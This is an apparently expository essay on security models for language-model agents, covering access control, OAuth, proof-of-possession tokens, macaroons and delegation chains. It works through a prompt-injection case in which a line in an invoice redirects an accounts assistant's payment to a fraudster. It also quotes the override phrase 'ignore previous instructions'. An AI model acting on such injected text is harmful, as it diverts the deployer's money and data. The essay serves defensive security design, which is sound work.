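# Security models for software clients that are autonomous language-model agents

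## What does access control assume about the program that makes a request?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read, change or use what in a computer system. A client is a program that sends requests, and a service is the system that receives them and holds the data or performs the action. A phone app that requests a bank balance is a client, and so is a script that copies a shop's orders into its accounts every night. For about fifty years, services have treated clients in much the same way. They find out who is asking, compare the request with rules written earlier, and then carry it out or refuse it.

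Language models have produced a new kind of client, the agent, in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. An agent composes its requests as it runs, so nobody has a list of them beforehand. Engineers have adapted the checks that people write before a run, based on the requests they expect. They have also begun to add continuous evaluation, which means judging repeatedly during the run whether the agent's behaviour fits what it was set up to do. Both responses take much of their vocabulary from 1970s work on shared computers.

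### The guard and the list

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) compares protection to a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard. The guard has to know which visitors may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove his identity. Authentication is this proof of identity. A person can use a password, while a program usually presents a secret key or a certificate. Authorisation is the decision to let that identity reach a particular object. The paper's glossary defines the entity that holds an authorisation as a principal. The principal is also the unit of accountability, so when something goes wrong, investigators look for the principal under whose name it happened.

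*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out when a component that guards access can be trusted. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and Anderson's panel worried that a user who was allowed to log in might write programs to seize control of it. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that every protected request must pass through and that the requester cannot alter. It checks each reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson drew this list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as READ or WRITE, in each cell.

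Anderson required that the mechanism be safe from tampering by any program, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Commercial machines of the day did not meet these conditions. On one Honeywell computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user's program. The operating system could not itself qualify as the mechanism, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

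The monitor works for any program, even a hostile one. But Anderson assumes that somebody outside the program has filled in the matrix correctly, and that a cell marked READ makes every read acceptable, whatever the reason for it. He also assumes authentication, since the monitor can look up the right row only if the requester has been identified.

Anderson also judged that engineers could already secure a machine that offered only queries or fixed transactions, provided they used cleared staff throughout, but could not yet secure one on which people wrote their own programs. The first kind could be secured because its possible requests formed a short, known list.

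Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience of this kind and offered them more as warnings than as absolute rules. Two of them recur throughout the later literature. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. The system must therefore be able to identify the source of every request, and designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. An administrator needs some knowledge of the job to apply this principle, and without it can only guess which privileges the program needs.

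### Roles, attributes and tokens

Filling in an access matrix cell by cell is impractical in an organisation with thousands of employees. Role-based access control instead attaches permissions to jobs, and whoever holds a job gets its permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the idea, before it had that name, with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of passengers on his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, call such rules identity-centric. The system authenticates a principal, gives it a fixed set of permissions, and checks its later actions against that set. A role works well when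 everyone who holds it needs roughly the same access from month to month.

Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about the requester, the object, the operation and the circumstances. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an owner who allows access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four. A company today might let a manager approve payments below £5,000, for her own department, from a company laptop. Such rules follow circumstances much more closely than roles do, but their author still has to decide beforehand which facts matter, and the service needs a trustworthy value for each fact when the request is made.

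On the web, a program usually sends an access token with each request instead of a password. The token is a string that an authorisation server issues to the program and the service can verify. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing access tokens. A token resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder called a capability, an "unforgeable ticket" whose holder may access the object named on it. Tokens commonly expire, and they carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". Scopes tend to be broad. For example, "send mail" covers any message to any address unless the service adds finer rules.

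The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes several terms that are often used interchangeably. A principal's authority is everything it may access or bring about. A permission is one allowed operation. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or of an enlarged grant. A token can carry part of a grant, but a list of scopes is not enough to show which agent is acting and for whom.

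### How a service vets an ordinary client

Suppose a company writes a program that runs every evening, reads the day's approved invoices from the ledger, and sends the bank a payment request for each. Before the program goes live, the bank holds an integration review. Its staff read a description of the program, ask which operations it will call and where it keeps its keys, and issue credentials with scopes that match those operations. For example, a program that only makes payments gets no scope for opening accounts.

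The bank also publishes a request schema, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts. A payment request must have an amount, a currency, a six-digit sort code, an eight-digit account number and a reference, and the bank's software rejects any request that does not match the schema. The bank's replies have a set structure too. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes traditional web services as having a schema, for example in the OpenAPI format, that completely specifies the structure of a response.

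Contract tests check the exchange between the two programs. The company's developers write down examples of the requests their program sends and the replies it needs, and both sides rerun the examples whenever either changes its code. If the bank renames a field, a failed test reveals the problem before the evening payment run. Rate limits cap the number of requests in a given period. If the evening run has never needed more than 150 payments, the bank might stop it at 300. This stops a program stuck in a loop and slows down a thief with a stolen key.

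All of these checks require some advance knowledge of what the program will request, but some require more than others. A rate limit requires only an estimate of volume. A schema requires the format of each request but leaves many of the values open, so any eight digits will pass as an account number. The review and the contract tests require the most, because someone has to name the operations and write sample exchanges before the program runs.

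This is a reasonable demand for an ordinary client. Zhou and Zhang note that in conventional distributed systems the code fixes the call graph, the map of which component calls which. The payees and amounts in the payment run change every evening, but the kinds of request and the order in which they can occur stay the same, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the source. A departure from the expected pattern is therefore informative, and conventional security architectures treat it as a possible violation, according to Tran and colleagues.

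### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes an office where the model lists the steps and a person carries them out one at a time, opening the calendar, finding the document, and sending the mail. With tools, the model can carry out those steps itself.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) traces the process for an agent that writes documentation for source code. The user gives the task and the code's directory. The agent collects a list of its available tools, which can read a file, write a file and fetch a web page. It then sends the model the task and the context, which is the material the model should take into account. If the model requests a tool, the surrounding program makes the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything back, and the model replies again. The agent may read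 a source file, fetch a page about a library that the file uses, and then write the documentation to a README file. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or when the surrounding program stops it, for instance after a timeout or too many calls.

The model reaches a service only indirectly, by writing a short piece of structured text that names an operation and its arguments, which ordinary software turns into a request. Each such request is a tool call. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions in one run and the results returned. Two runs of the same task can have different trajectories because each choice depends on what the model has read so far.

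Most agents could not communicate with most services without a common format. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced one in 2024, called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers previously had to build a separate connection for every new data source. The Model Context Protocol project now defines MCP as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. In its post announcing the 28 July 2026 version, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though downloads are only a loose measure of use (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

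"Client" has a narrower meaning in the Model Context Protocol (2026) than in access control generally. The protocol calls the application that runs the model the host, and uses "client" for a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. In access control generally, the host and its connectors together count as the client, and the server is on the service's side.

The host first asks a server for its list of tools and receives a name, a plain-language description and an argument schema for each one. A weather tool, for example, might require a location as text. Later the model picks a tool, and the host sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these calls, requires a server to validate all inputs, enforce access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise its outputs. The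 server may also limit its list to the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Since the July version, every request has been self-contained, with the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can authorise or count calls without reading the message body.

The checks that services apply to ordinary clients carry over almost unchanged to language-model agents, as do the old principles behind them. For example, a server that keeps a shopping basket between calls gives the model an identifier for the basket, and the model passes it back each time. Under the specification's guidance, the server should treat the identifier as a name and never as a capability, and should check the caller's authorisation on every call, which is the principle of complete mediation.

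When an ordinary client sends a malformed request, the error usually goes to a log for a programmer to read. In the Model Context Protocol, a validation error, such as one for a departure date in the past, should go back to the model as text so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. A refusal therefore becomes input to the agent's next decision. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but because this is only a recommendation, a product without a confirmation prompt can still conform.

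Whatever a tool returns is added to the model's context, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker can put it in a web page, a document or a tool's output. SQL injection is an older, similar attack, in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a form and a careless program runs it. Zheng and Zhang say the two attacks differ in how the input is parsed. A database follows a fixed grammar, so programmers can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model receives both as natural language and interprets them probabilistically.

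### An invoice for £1,840

For example, a company might replace its evening payment program with an accounts assistant. The company is the deployer, the organisation that sets up the agent and is responsible for it. The assistant's overall purpose is to pay approved supplier invoices. The user, an employee in the finance office, gives it the single task of paying a particular invoice for £1,840.

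The assistant has four tools, which let it read mail, read the supplier register, send mail and make payments. The register is the company's own record of its suppliers and their bank accounts. In a likely trajectory, the assistant opens the message with the invoice attached, looks up the supplier in the register and makes the payment. Nobody has prescribed that order. The assistant might also search older messages for a missing reference or write to the supplier with a question, and either would sometimes be sensible.

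A line in the invoice file gives new bank details for the supplier that differ from those in the register. Suppliers do announce changes of bank on their invoices, but fraudsters send the same sort of line. The line is a prompt injection by the definition above if the model treats it as an instruction to pay the new account, but not if the model treats it as a claim to check against the register. The payment tool takes an amount, a sort code, an account number and a reference, and it would accept either account because both have the right number of digits.

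## Which of those assumptions fail when the program is an agent?

Suppose the company's old payment program takes the amount from the ledger and the account number from the supplier register. It would pay the £1,840 invoice correctly, because the line with the new bank details is in the invoice file, which the program never opens. To divert the money, a fraudster would have to change the register, the ledger or the program's code.

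The accounts assistant does open the file, and the whole text goes into the model's context. If the model treats the line as an instruction, it writes a payment call with the right amount and reference but the fraudster's account. The bank then checks the request. The token is genuine, belongs to the company's assistant and has a scope that covers payments. The request fits the schema, and one payment is well below the rate limit. All the checks work as designed, and the bank sends the money to the fraudster.

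None of these checks compares the account with the register, which the bank has never seen. The bank could do without that comparison while the client was a fixed program, because the program's code took every account number from the register, and reviewers could read that code before they issued credentials. When an agent replaces the program, the bank's checks stay the same, but the client's code no longer ensures that account numbers come from the register.

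### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a much older case of a program misusing its authority on somebody else's behalf. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

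The compiler had two sources of authority, the licence for its statistics and the user's own permissions for the debugging output, and it could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Such a program is a confused deputy, which somebody with less authority induces to use its own authority for them. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not have supplied one.

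The accounts assistant is a deputy too. It holds the company's authority to pay. The invoice's author has no such authority but supplies an account number. If the injection succeeds, the invoice text determines the call and the company's token authorises it. A capability would prevent this only if it named the payee. The assistant's token is roughly a capability to pay anyone, so the model chooses the account after reading the invoice.

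### Instructions and data in one channel

Database programmers can defend reliably against SQL injection by using parameterised queries, in which they mark the places for outside values beforehand so that the database never interprets those values as commands. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or by training models to prioritise the developers' instructions. He is warier of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions",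 because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

Ordinary checks on requests do not help much with this. Zheng and Zhang point out that input validation, OAuth scopes and rate limits do not address free text in tool results. They found that the reference software kit for the Model Context Protocol did none of the sanitising of tool outputs that the protocol requires. Deciding what a sanitiser should remove is also hard, because a fraudulent notice of new bank details in an invoice can have the same wording as a genuine one.

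Zhou and Zhang distinguish the influence a source may have on a decision from the authority to make it. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both are relevant to the task, but the directory only determines who receives a report the user has already agreed to send, while copying in Bob would widen the disclosure without anyone's approval.

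Restricting the format of an answer does not remove the problem. If a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, a one-word "yes" can still cause confidential data to be sent outside the organisation. The software has to check whether that source had the authority to give that approval. For the accounts assistant, this would mean recording that the account must come from the register, regardless of what is on an invoice.

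### The plan comes after the grant

Someone has to give the agent its authority before the agent has a complete plan, a problem Zhou and Zhang list first among the difficulties of agent access control. An agent may find the resource it needs only after examining earlier results, so the grant has to allow exploration. The assistant can read all of the finance office's mail because a missing reference might be in any old message, though on most runs it needs only the message with the invoice.

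Least privilege also becomes harder to define. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report, one that processes approved records locally and one that retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so software that removes only the permissions a plan doesn't need would leave them all in place, even though the task could be done without them. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system first look for a plan $\pi$ that is good enough for the goal and satisfies $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, where $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions the plan needs and $G$ is the set already granted. The system would ask for more permissions only if it found no such plan. This is sensible, but it assumes that the system can list a plan's permissions in advance, and the plan may change after the first tool result.

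An analyst can work out an ordinary program's expected behaviour from its source code. In 2001, David Wagner and Drew Dean showed how to do this for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Their analysis models the orders in which the code can make its calls, and a monitor compares the running program with the model. A call outside the model suggests that an attacker has taken control of the program. Models learned from sample runs raise false alarms whenever the program takes a legitimate path that the samples missed. A model built from every path in the source avoids these false alarms, but it still misses attacks that keep to the expected calls.

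The same analysis yields almost nothing for an agent, because the agent's code is only the loop around the language model. A behaviour model derived from that code would be accurate, but it would allow any tool, in any order, with any arguments, so it would never raise an alarm about a payment. The next request depends on the language model's numerical weights and all the input it has received so far, and nobody can work out the expected requests from those as a reviewer can from a script.

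### Testing covers some of the paths

Instead of reading the code, testers usually run the agent many times and watch what it does. But with four tools, ten calls can come in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences, not counting differences in arguments or message content. A script can also receive endless different inputs, but its code sorts them into a limited number of branches that testers can exercise one by one, and an agent has no such list. An agent that passes a test once may also fail it the next time, because a model's output is usually partly random.

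Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies to see what researchers had tested so far. They looked closely at 22 that attacked working agents and published code, prompts or other material, and at 11 security benchmarks. Most of the attacks worked through prompts, memory or tools, and most of the targets were single agents. Researchers gave less attention to threats that persist or develop over long runs. Baek and colleagues stress that the 22 studies are a selection, and ten of the 11 benchmarks come from those same studies, so the two groups are not independent evidence. A deployer who relied on this material would learn mainly about fairly direct attacks on single agents.

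Baek and colleagues also found limited testing of defences against attackers who adapt. This matters for approval before release because a test suite contains attacks written in advance, whereas a real attacker who fails with one invoice can reword the line and send another.

### Changes after approval

Hardy noted that the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff added the licence. Agents have more parts that can change in this way. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so a schema check doesn't detect the change. They propose that each tool carry an explicit description of the data it may send, who may receive it and what it may change, but someone has to keep that description up to date.

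The model can also change. If the company moves its assistant to a newer model, the token, scopes and list of tools stay the same, but the new model may respond differently to the same invoice. Contract tests that would catch a renamed field would miss a change in how readily the model accepts a supplier's claims.

Limits can also be lost between the user's approval and the service. Suppose a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but issues a token for "send mail". Zhou and Zhang observe that the mail service can correctly validate this token and still deliver anything to Bob. A script with the same broad token would still write to Alice, because her address is in its code or settings.

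Safe retries also depend on the client's code. If the bank's reply to a payment never arrives, a well-written script sends the identical request again with the same identifier, and a bank that detects duplicates will not pay twice. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might change the reference or split the £1,840 into two payments, which would look like new requests to the bank. Until someone asks the bank what happened to the first payment, a valid token doesn't show that the task still allows another.

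### What Rice's theorem rules out

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make the more sweeping claim, in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), that fixed permissions cannot govern agents. They base this on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. Under the theorem, if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. No algorithm can solve the closely related halting problem either, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

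An agent is safe in this sense if it never, on any input, produces actions that violate its permission set. Shi and colleagues show that no verifier can decide this before the run for every agent. They suppose that such a verifier exists, then take an arbitrary program M with an input w and build an agent instructed to ignore everything from outside, simulate M on w, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if M halts. This agent is unsafe exactly when M halts on w, so the verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

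The proof holds for agents that can simulate any program. But it would work just as well for a short script, so it doesn't explain why agents are harder to control than scripts. Deployed agents also tend to stop at a time limit or a maximum number of calls. For a run of bounded length, the question can be answered in principle, but there are too many possible inputs to answer it in practice.

A system can sometimes stop a program from breaking a rule even when it can't determine in advance whether the program will break it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares analyses that accept or reject a program before it runs with monitors that intervene while it runs. One of its example policies forbids a program to write to the first 512 cells of its storage, which represent the boot sector of a disk. No analysis can decide in advance,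 for every program, whether it will obey this policy, but a monitor can enforce it by intervening when the program is about to write to one of those cells.

The same approach works for the agent in the proof. The agent simulates M and, if M halts, requests the deletion, which the operating system refuses because the agent has no permission to delete. Nobody needs to know beforehand whether M halts. Analysis before the run can also be useful, provided it rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. Hamlen and colleagues note that an analyst who cannot decide whether programs eventually stop can still accept only those that stop within 100 steps, although this rejects some harmless slower ones.

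Shi and colleagues extend their argument to systems that judge each action in its current context. An agent might list the contents of a directory, which looks harmless, and then delete everything. To foresee the deletion, a checker would have to predict the rest of the run. That seems unnecessary, because the checker can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, and it can keep a record of earlier actions to help it decide. Cases are harder when every action is permitted and only the combination does harm.

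Hamlen and colleagues show that, to enforce a policy, a monitor must be able to observe the relevant events and decide, from the record so far, whether the program is about to break the policy. A monitor also cannot guarantee that something will eventually happen, so it could block the payment to the fraudster but could not make the assistant pay the supplier.

The need for the monitor to observe the right events causes the most trouble with agents. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A monitor that receives only the name of the operation cannot distinguish these uses, however much computing power it has. This example supports their view that a fixed list of permissions is not enough more strongly than the theorem does.

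### The case for the old principles

Despite these difficulties, one could argue that agents need only more careful use of the old security model, not a new one. The confused deputy problem is decades older than language models, and monitors can stop forbidden actions even by programs that nobody can analyse. David C advises designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code outside the model that limits what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

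The first piece of advice works well for the invoice. The company could make its payment tool refuse any payment to an account outside the supplier register or for an amount that differs from the approved invoice. The injected line would then fail even if the model acted on it. Anderson's panel would have recognised this check as a reference monitor with a more detailed list of what is authorised.

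The rule about privileges is harder to follow, because the assistant's job is to read messages from suppliers and then pay them. The company would have to split the work so that one model reads the message and passes on only an invoice number, and a separate component makes the payment. If a supplier really changed banks, an employee would have to update the register first, which many finance departments would want anyway.

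Tran and colleagues come close to this conservative position. They would start an agent with no access to other systems and give it, for each task, revocable capabilities that specify the destination, the kind of data and the purpose of the transfer. A component outside the agent would enforce them, since an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably stop its own leaks. However, they do not think fixed rules are enough, because rules that block unapproved destinations cannot stop an agent from sending too much information to an approved one. For example, medical details that are appropriate in a health application violate privacy if the agent sends them to a restaurant-booking service.

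Tran and colleagues offer a reference design and argue for it, but they do not measure how well it works. The example of the accounts assistant suggests they are right about the limit. The assistant may properly email a supplier to ask about an invoice. If the email also mentions what a competing supplier charges, the recipient is still approved, the scope still covers sending mail, and the message still fits the schema. To catch the disclosure, a checker would have to read the message and know why the assistant was writing.

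## How does a service know which agent is calling and for whom?

When the bank paid out the £1,840, it at least knew that the request came from the company's assistant, because the assistant had its own token. Many agents have no identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people give agents their passwords, or run agents on their computers under their own accounts. If the finance employee had shared her bank login with the assistant, the bank's records would show that she had paid the fraudster herself. If she denied it, the bank would have little evidence either way.

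South (2025) edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for logging in on the web. The paper argues that delegation should replace impersonation. Under delegation, an agent presents its own identity and proof that a particular user has lent it some authority. The service has to authenticate both the agent's software and the user, and it needs a record of which permissions the user meant to grant.

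None of this helps when an agent uses a web browser to click through the bank's pages as the employee would. The agent then uses her logged-in session and, as South points out, bypasses the authorisation checks on the bank's API.

### From consent to payment

Suppose the bank supports delegation and the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The host, the application that runs the model, sends her browser to the bank's authorisation server, where she logs in and reads what the assistant would be allowed to do. If she agrees, the server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the host exchanges the code for an access token.

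A malicious program on her computer might intercept the code. A technique called Proof Key for Code Exchange makes the code useless to a thief. The host generates a random secret at the start and sends the server a hash of it, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. To collect the token, the host must then send the secret itself. South reports that the technique is mandatory in OAuth 2.1, the version that the developers of the Model Context Protocol have converged on.

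The token is often a JSON Web Token, a list of named fields with the issuer's digital signature. In the invoice example, it might contain the fields below. The field names come from OAuth and related standards, and the values are made up.

| Field | Value for the invoice | What the bank does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The bank's authorisation server | Finds the right key to check the signature |
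| `sub` (subject) | The finance employee | Looks up whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` (actor) | The accounts assistant | Records which agent is using that authority |
| `aud` (audience) | The bank's payment service | Refuses the token at any other service |
| `authorization_details` | One payment of £1,840 to the supplier's account, with the invoice number | Compares it with the payment request |
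| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the assistant's public key | Checks that the sender holds the matching private key |
| `exp` (expiry) | Ten minutes after issue | Refuses the token after that time |
| `jti` (token identifier) | A unique number | Recognises this token if someone revokes it |

The host attaches the token to the payment request, so the model doesn't need to see it. Keeping the token hidden from the model is safer, because an injected instruction could cause the model to reveal it.

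The detailed permission in the fifth row comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that, according to NIST, grew out of concern about broad, fixed scopes. The standard's examples include a bank payment with an amount and a payee's account. With this token, unlike the assistant's original one, the bank would refuse to pay the fraudster's account, provided the account in the token came from the supplier register.

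South judges that OAuth works well in simple cases, such as an employee's agent using the company's own tools while she waits. It may be inadequate when an agent works across organisations or continues after the user has left. A long task can outlast its token, so the host needs a way to renew the token without gaining wider permissions.

OAuth also has trouble with an agent that several people share. For example, the finance team might put the assistant in a group chat where a clerk may approve payments up to £500 and a manager up to £5,000. The clerk posts the invoice, the manager comments on it, and the assistant acts on the whole conversation. The subject field normally identifies one person, and South knows of no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

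### Proving which program is asking

The name in the actor field is only as reliable as the process that put it there. The Model Context Protocol at one stage relied on dynamic registration, in which any client could register with a server and obtain credentials, so a fraudster's program could register as "accounts assistant" as easily as the real one. Dynamic registration makes it easy to connect many clients to many servers, but South calls it a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

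Inside an organisation, administrators can do better with workload identity, an identity for a running piece of software. A common framework for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which the SPIRE software implements. When a program starts and asks for an identity, SPIRE checks facts that the program cannot easily fake, such as which machine it is on and which packaged version of the code is running. If these match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically. Nobody has to store a permanent password in a configuration file, one of the places where NIST says agents' keys often sit unprotected.

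A workload identity belongs to the program and provides little information about the agent's behaviour. The accounts assistant keeps the same certificate if the company rewrites its instructions, and also while a malicious invoice is in the model's context. It is also not settled what an agent's identity should include. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which facts about an agent are essential to its identity, and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task.

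The certificate helps the assistant obtain a token, but someone could still steal the token afterwards. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, ties the token to one holder. The host creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and has the authorisation server put a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the host signs a message containing the type of request, the service's address, the time and a unique number. The bank checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot produce the signature without the private key.

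Signing requests protects against many credential thefts, but not against prompt injection. An assistant deceived by a malicious invoice is still the rightful holder of its credential, so its host would correctly sign the fraudulent request. The signature also doesn't cover the amount or the payee, which are in the request body.

Some designs therefore keep the service's credentials away from the agent. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP, a separate program called the custodian holds them. The user approves a standardized description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. In the invoice example, the assistant could request the payment but not send it, and the custodian would not carry out a request that named a different account. The design relies on the user noticing what the description contains.

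### Handing the payment to another agent

The assistant might pass the payment to a second agent, such as an outside provider's payments agent. It could give that agent its token, but then the bank would treat the second agent's calls as the assistant's. If the token used DPoP, the second agent couldn't use it without the assistant's private key.

When an employee's assistant hands a task to a payments agent, the two agents can be identified using an OAuth standard called token exchange. The authorisation server receives the first token and proof of the payments agent's identity, then issues a second token. The new token lists the employee as the subject, the payments agent as the current actor and, in a nested field, the assistant as the previous actor. Each further hand-over adds another layer. Under the standard, services must ignore previous actors when they make access decisions. An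 investigator can use the chain to work out what happened, but the bank can't use it as a basis for refusing a payment because of an earlier agent.

The second token should also carry less authority than the first. An authorisation server can arrange this at each exchange, but some tokens allow the holder to narrow them without contacting anyone. Researchers at Google described one such design, the macaroon, in 2014, and Zhou and Zhang report its use in CAPMAS, a recent delegation scheme for agents. A macaroon uses an HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The bank keeps a secret key $K$ and calculates

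$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathit{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

where $\mathit{id}$ identifies the grant and $c_i$ is the $i$-th condition on its use. The holder receives the identifier, the list of conditions and only the last code, $s_n$. Anyone who has $s_n$ can add a condition and calculate $s_{n+1}$. To remove the last condition, they would need $s_{n-1}$, which they cannot work out from $s_n$. When the macaroon comes back, the bank recalculates the codes from $K$ and checks each condition against the request.

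The assistant might start with a macaroon for payments up to £5,000. Before passing it to the payments agent, the assistant could add conditions that limit the amount to £1,840 and the payee to this supplier. The payments agent could add further conditions for an agent of its own, but it could never restore the £5,000 limit.

Because the bank needs the secret key to check a macaroon, the design suits a service that issues its own tokens. Other schemes use public-key signatures, which anyone can check. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published one in which every hand-over adds a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what. Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and a service can check the whole chain offline.

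All of these schemes guarantee that a delegate has no more authority than the agent that appointed it, but not that it has only the authority it needs. An assistant with permission to send mail can pass that permission on unchanged. Deciding how much authority to remove is a separate problem, which some systems leave to a language model.

Requests also pass through several programs inside one organisation. The company's payment call might go from a gateway to an invoice service and then to the ledger, and the ledger may be able to identify only the invoice service as the caller. Transaction tokens, a specification still in development, address this by having a trusted server inside the organisation issue a short-lived signed record of who started the request and what it is for. Each program passes the record along. NIST mentions these tokens as a way to keep narrowing authority as it passes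 along chains of people and agents.

### Withdrawn grants and shared limits

Suppose the employee approves the payment, then notices the strange bank details five minutes later and revokes the grant. If the assistant hasn't yet sent the request, the bank can refuse it when it arrives. If the request is already with the bank, cancelling the assistant's token doesn't cancel the payment, and someone has to ask the bank to stop it. Once the money has arrived, revocation achieves nothing. Zhou and Zhang explain that the same is true of information. The company can stop the assistant from reading more mail, but it needs other controls on what the assistant has already stored, and it cannot recall what a recipient already has.

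The bank must also find out if she revokes the grant. A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, but the signature stays valid after a revocation. If tokens expire after ten minutes, a revoked token keeps working for at most ten minutes. To learn of a revocation sooner, the bank has to ask the issuer about every token or receive a list of cancelled ones, which loses some of the benefit of offline checks.

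With delegation, the payments agent's token should stop working when the employee withdraws the assistant's authority. But a second employee may have separately authorised the same payments agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats grants as links in a graph. When someone revokes a grant, an agent keeps its access only if at least one independent path of authority still leads to it.

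Delegation can break spending limits even when nobody revokes anything. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Neither delegate has more authority than its parent, so a token whose authority can only shrink would pass every check, but together the delegates can buy two items. In general, $n$ delegates that each receive the full limit $L$ can spend up to $nL$ in total.

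Dividing the limit among the delegates would prevent this, but a single item can't be divided, and with money, one delegate may run short while another has some left over. Zhou and Zhang instead suggest a shared record of how much remains. Before buying, a delegate reserves what it needs, and the system checks the remaining amount and makes the reservation in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, both delegates could check, find one item left, and each reserve it. Another system in their survey, Bounded Agents, records each session's history and budget, and its guarantee about combined actions likewise relies on the system deciding requests one at a time.

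Even a single agent can exceed the limit by retrying a payment. After a timeout, it may send a changed request that the bank cannot recognise as a duplicate. The shared record helps if it keeps the money reserved until someone learns the outcome of the first attempt. Suppose the assistant reserved the full £1,840 for the invoice before its first attempt. If it then tries two payments of £920, there is nothing left to reserve, and both fail. The software around the model has to attach each attempt to the invoice, because the model might describe the second attempt as a new job.

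Revoking the grant after the timeout would block another attempt but would not show whether the first had succeeded. The bank's duplicate detection may not show this either, because a service may discard a repeated request without reporting what happened to the original. Someone has to query the outcome of the first request. Database engineers have long had techniques for handling reservations and duplicate requests, and for reversing earlier steps with compensating transactions. Besides the problem of changed retries, Zhou and Zhang point out that no compensating step can undo a disclosure to an outsider.

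A token alone cannot solve these problems. It can include a spending limit, but the amount already spent changes after the server issues the token, so a system that every delegate must go through has to track the total.

### Where the standards stand

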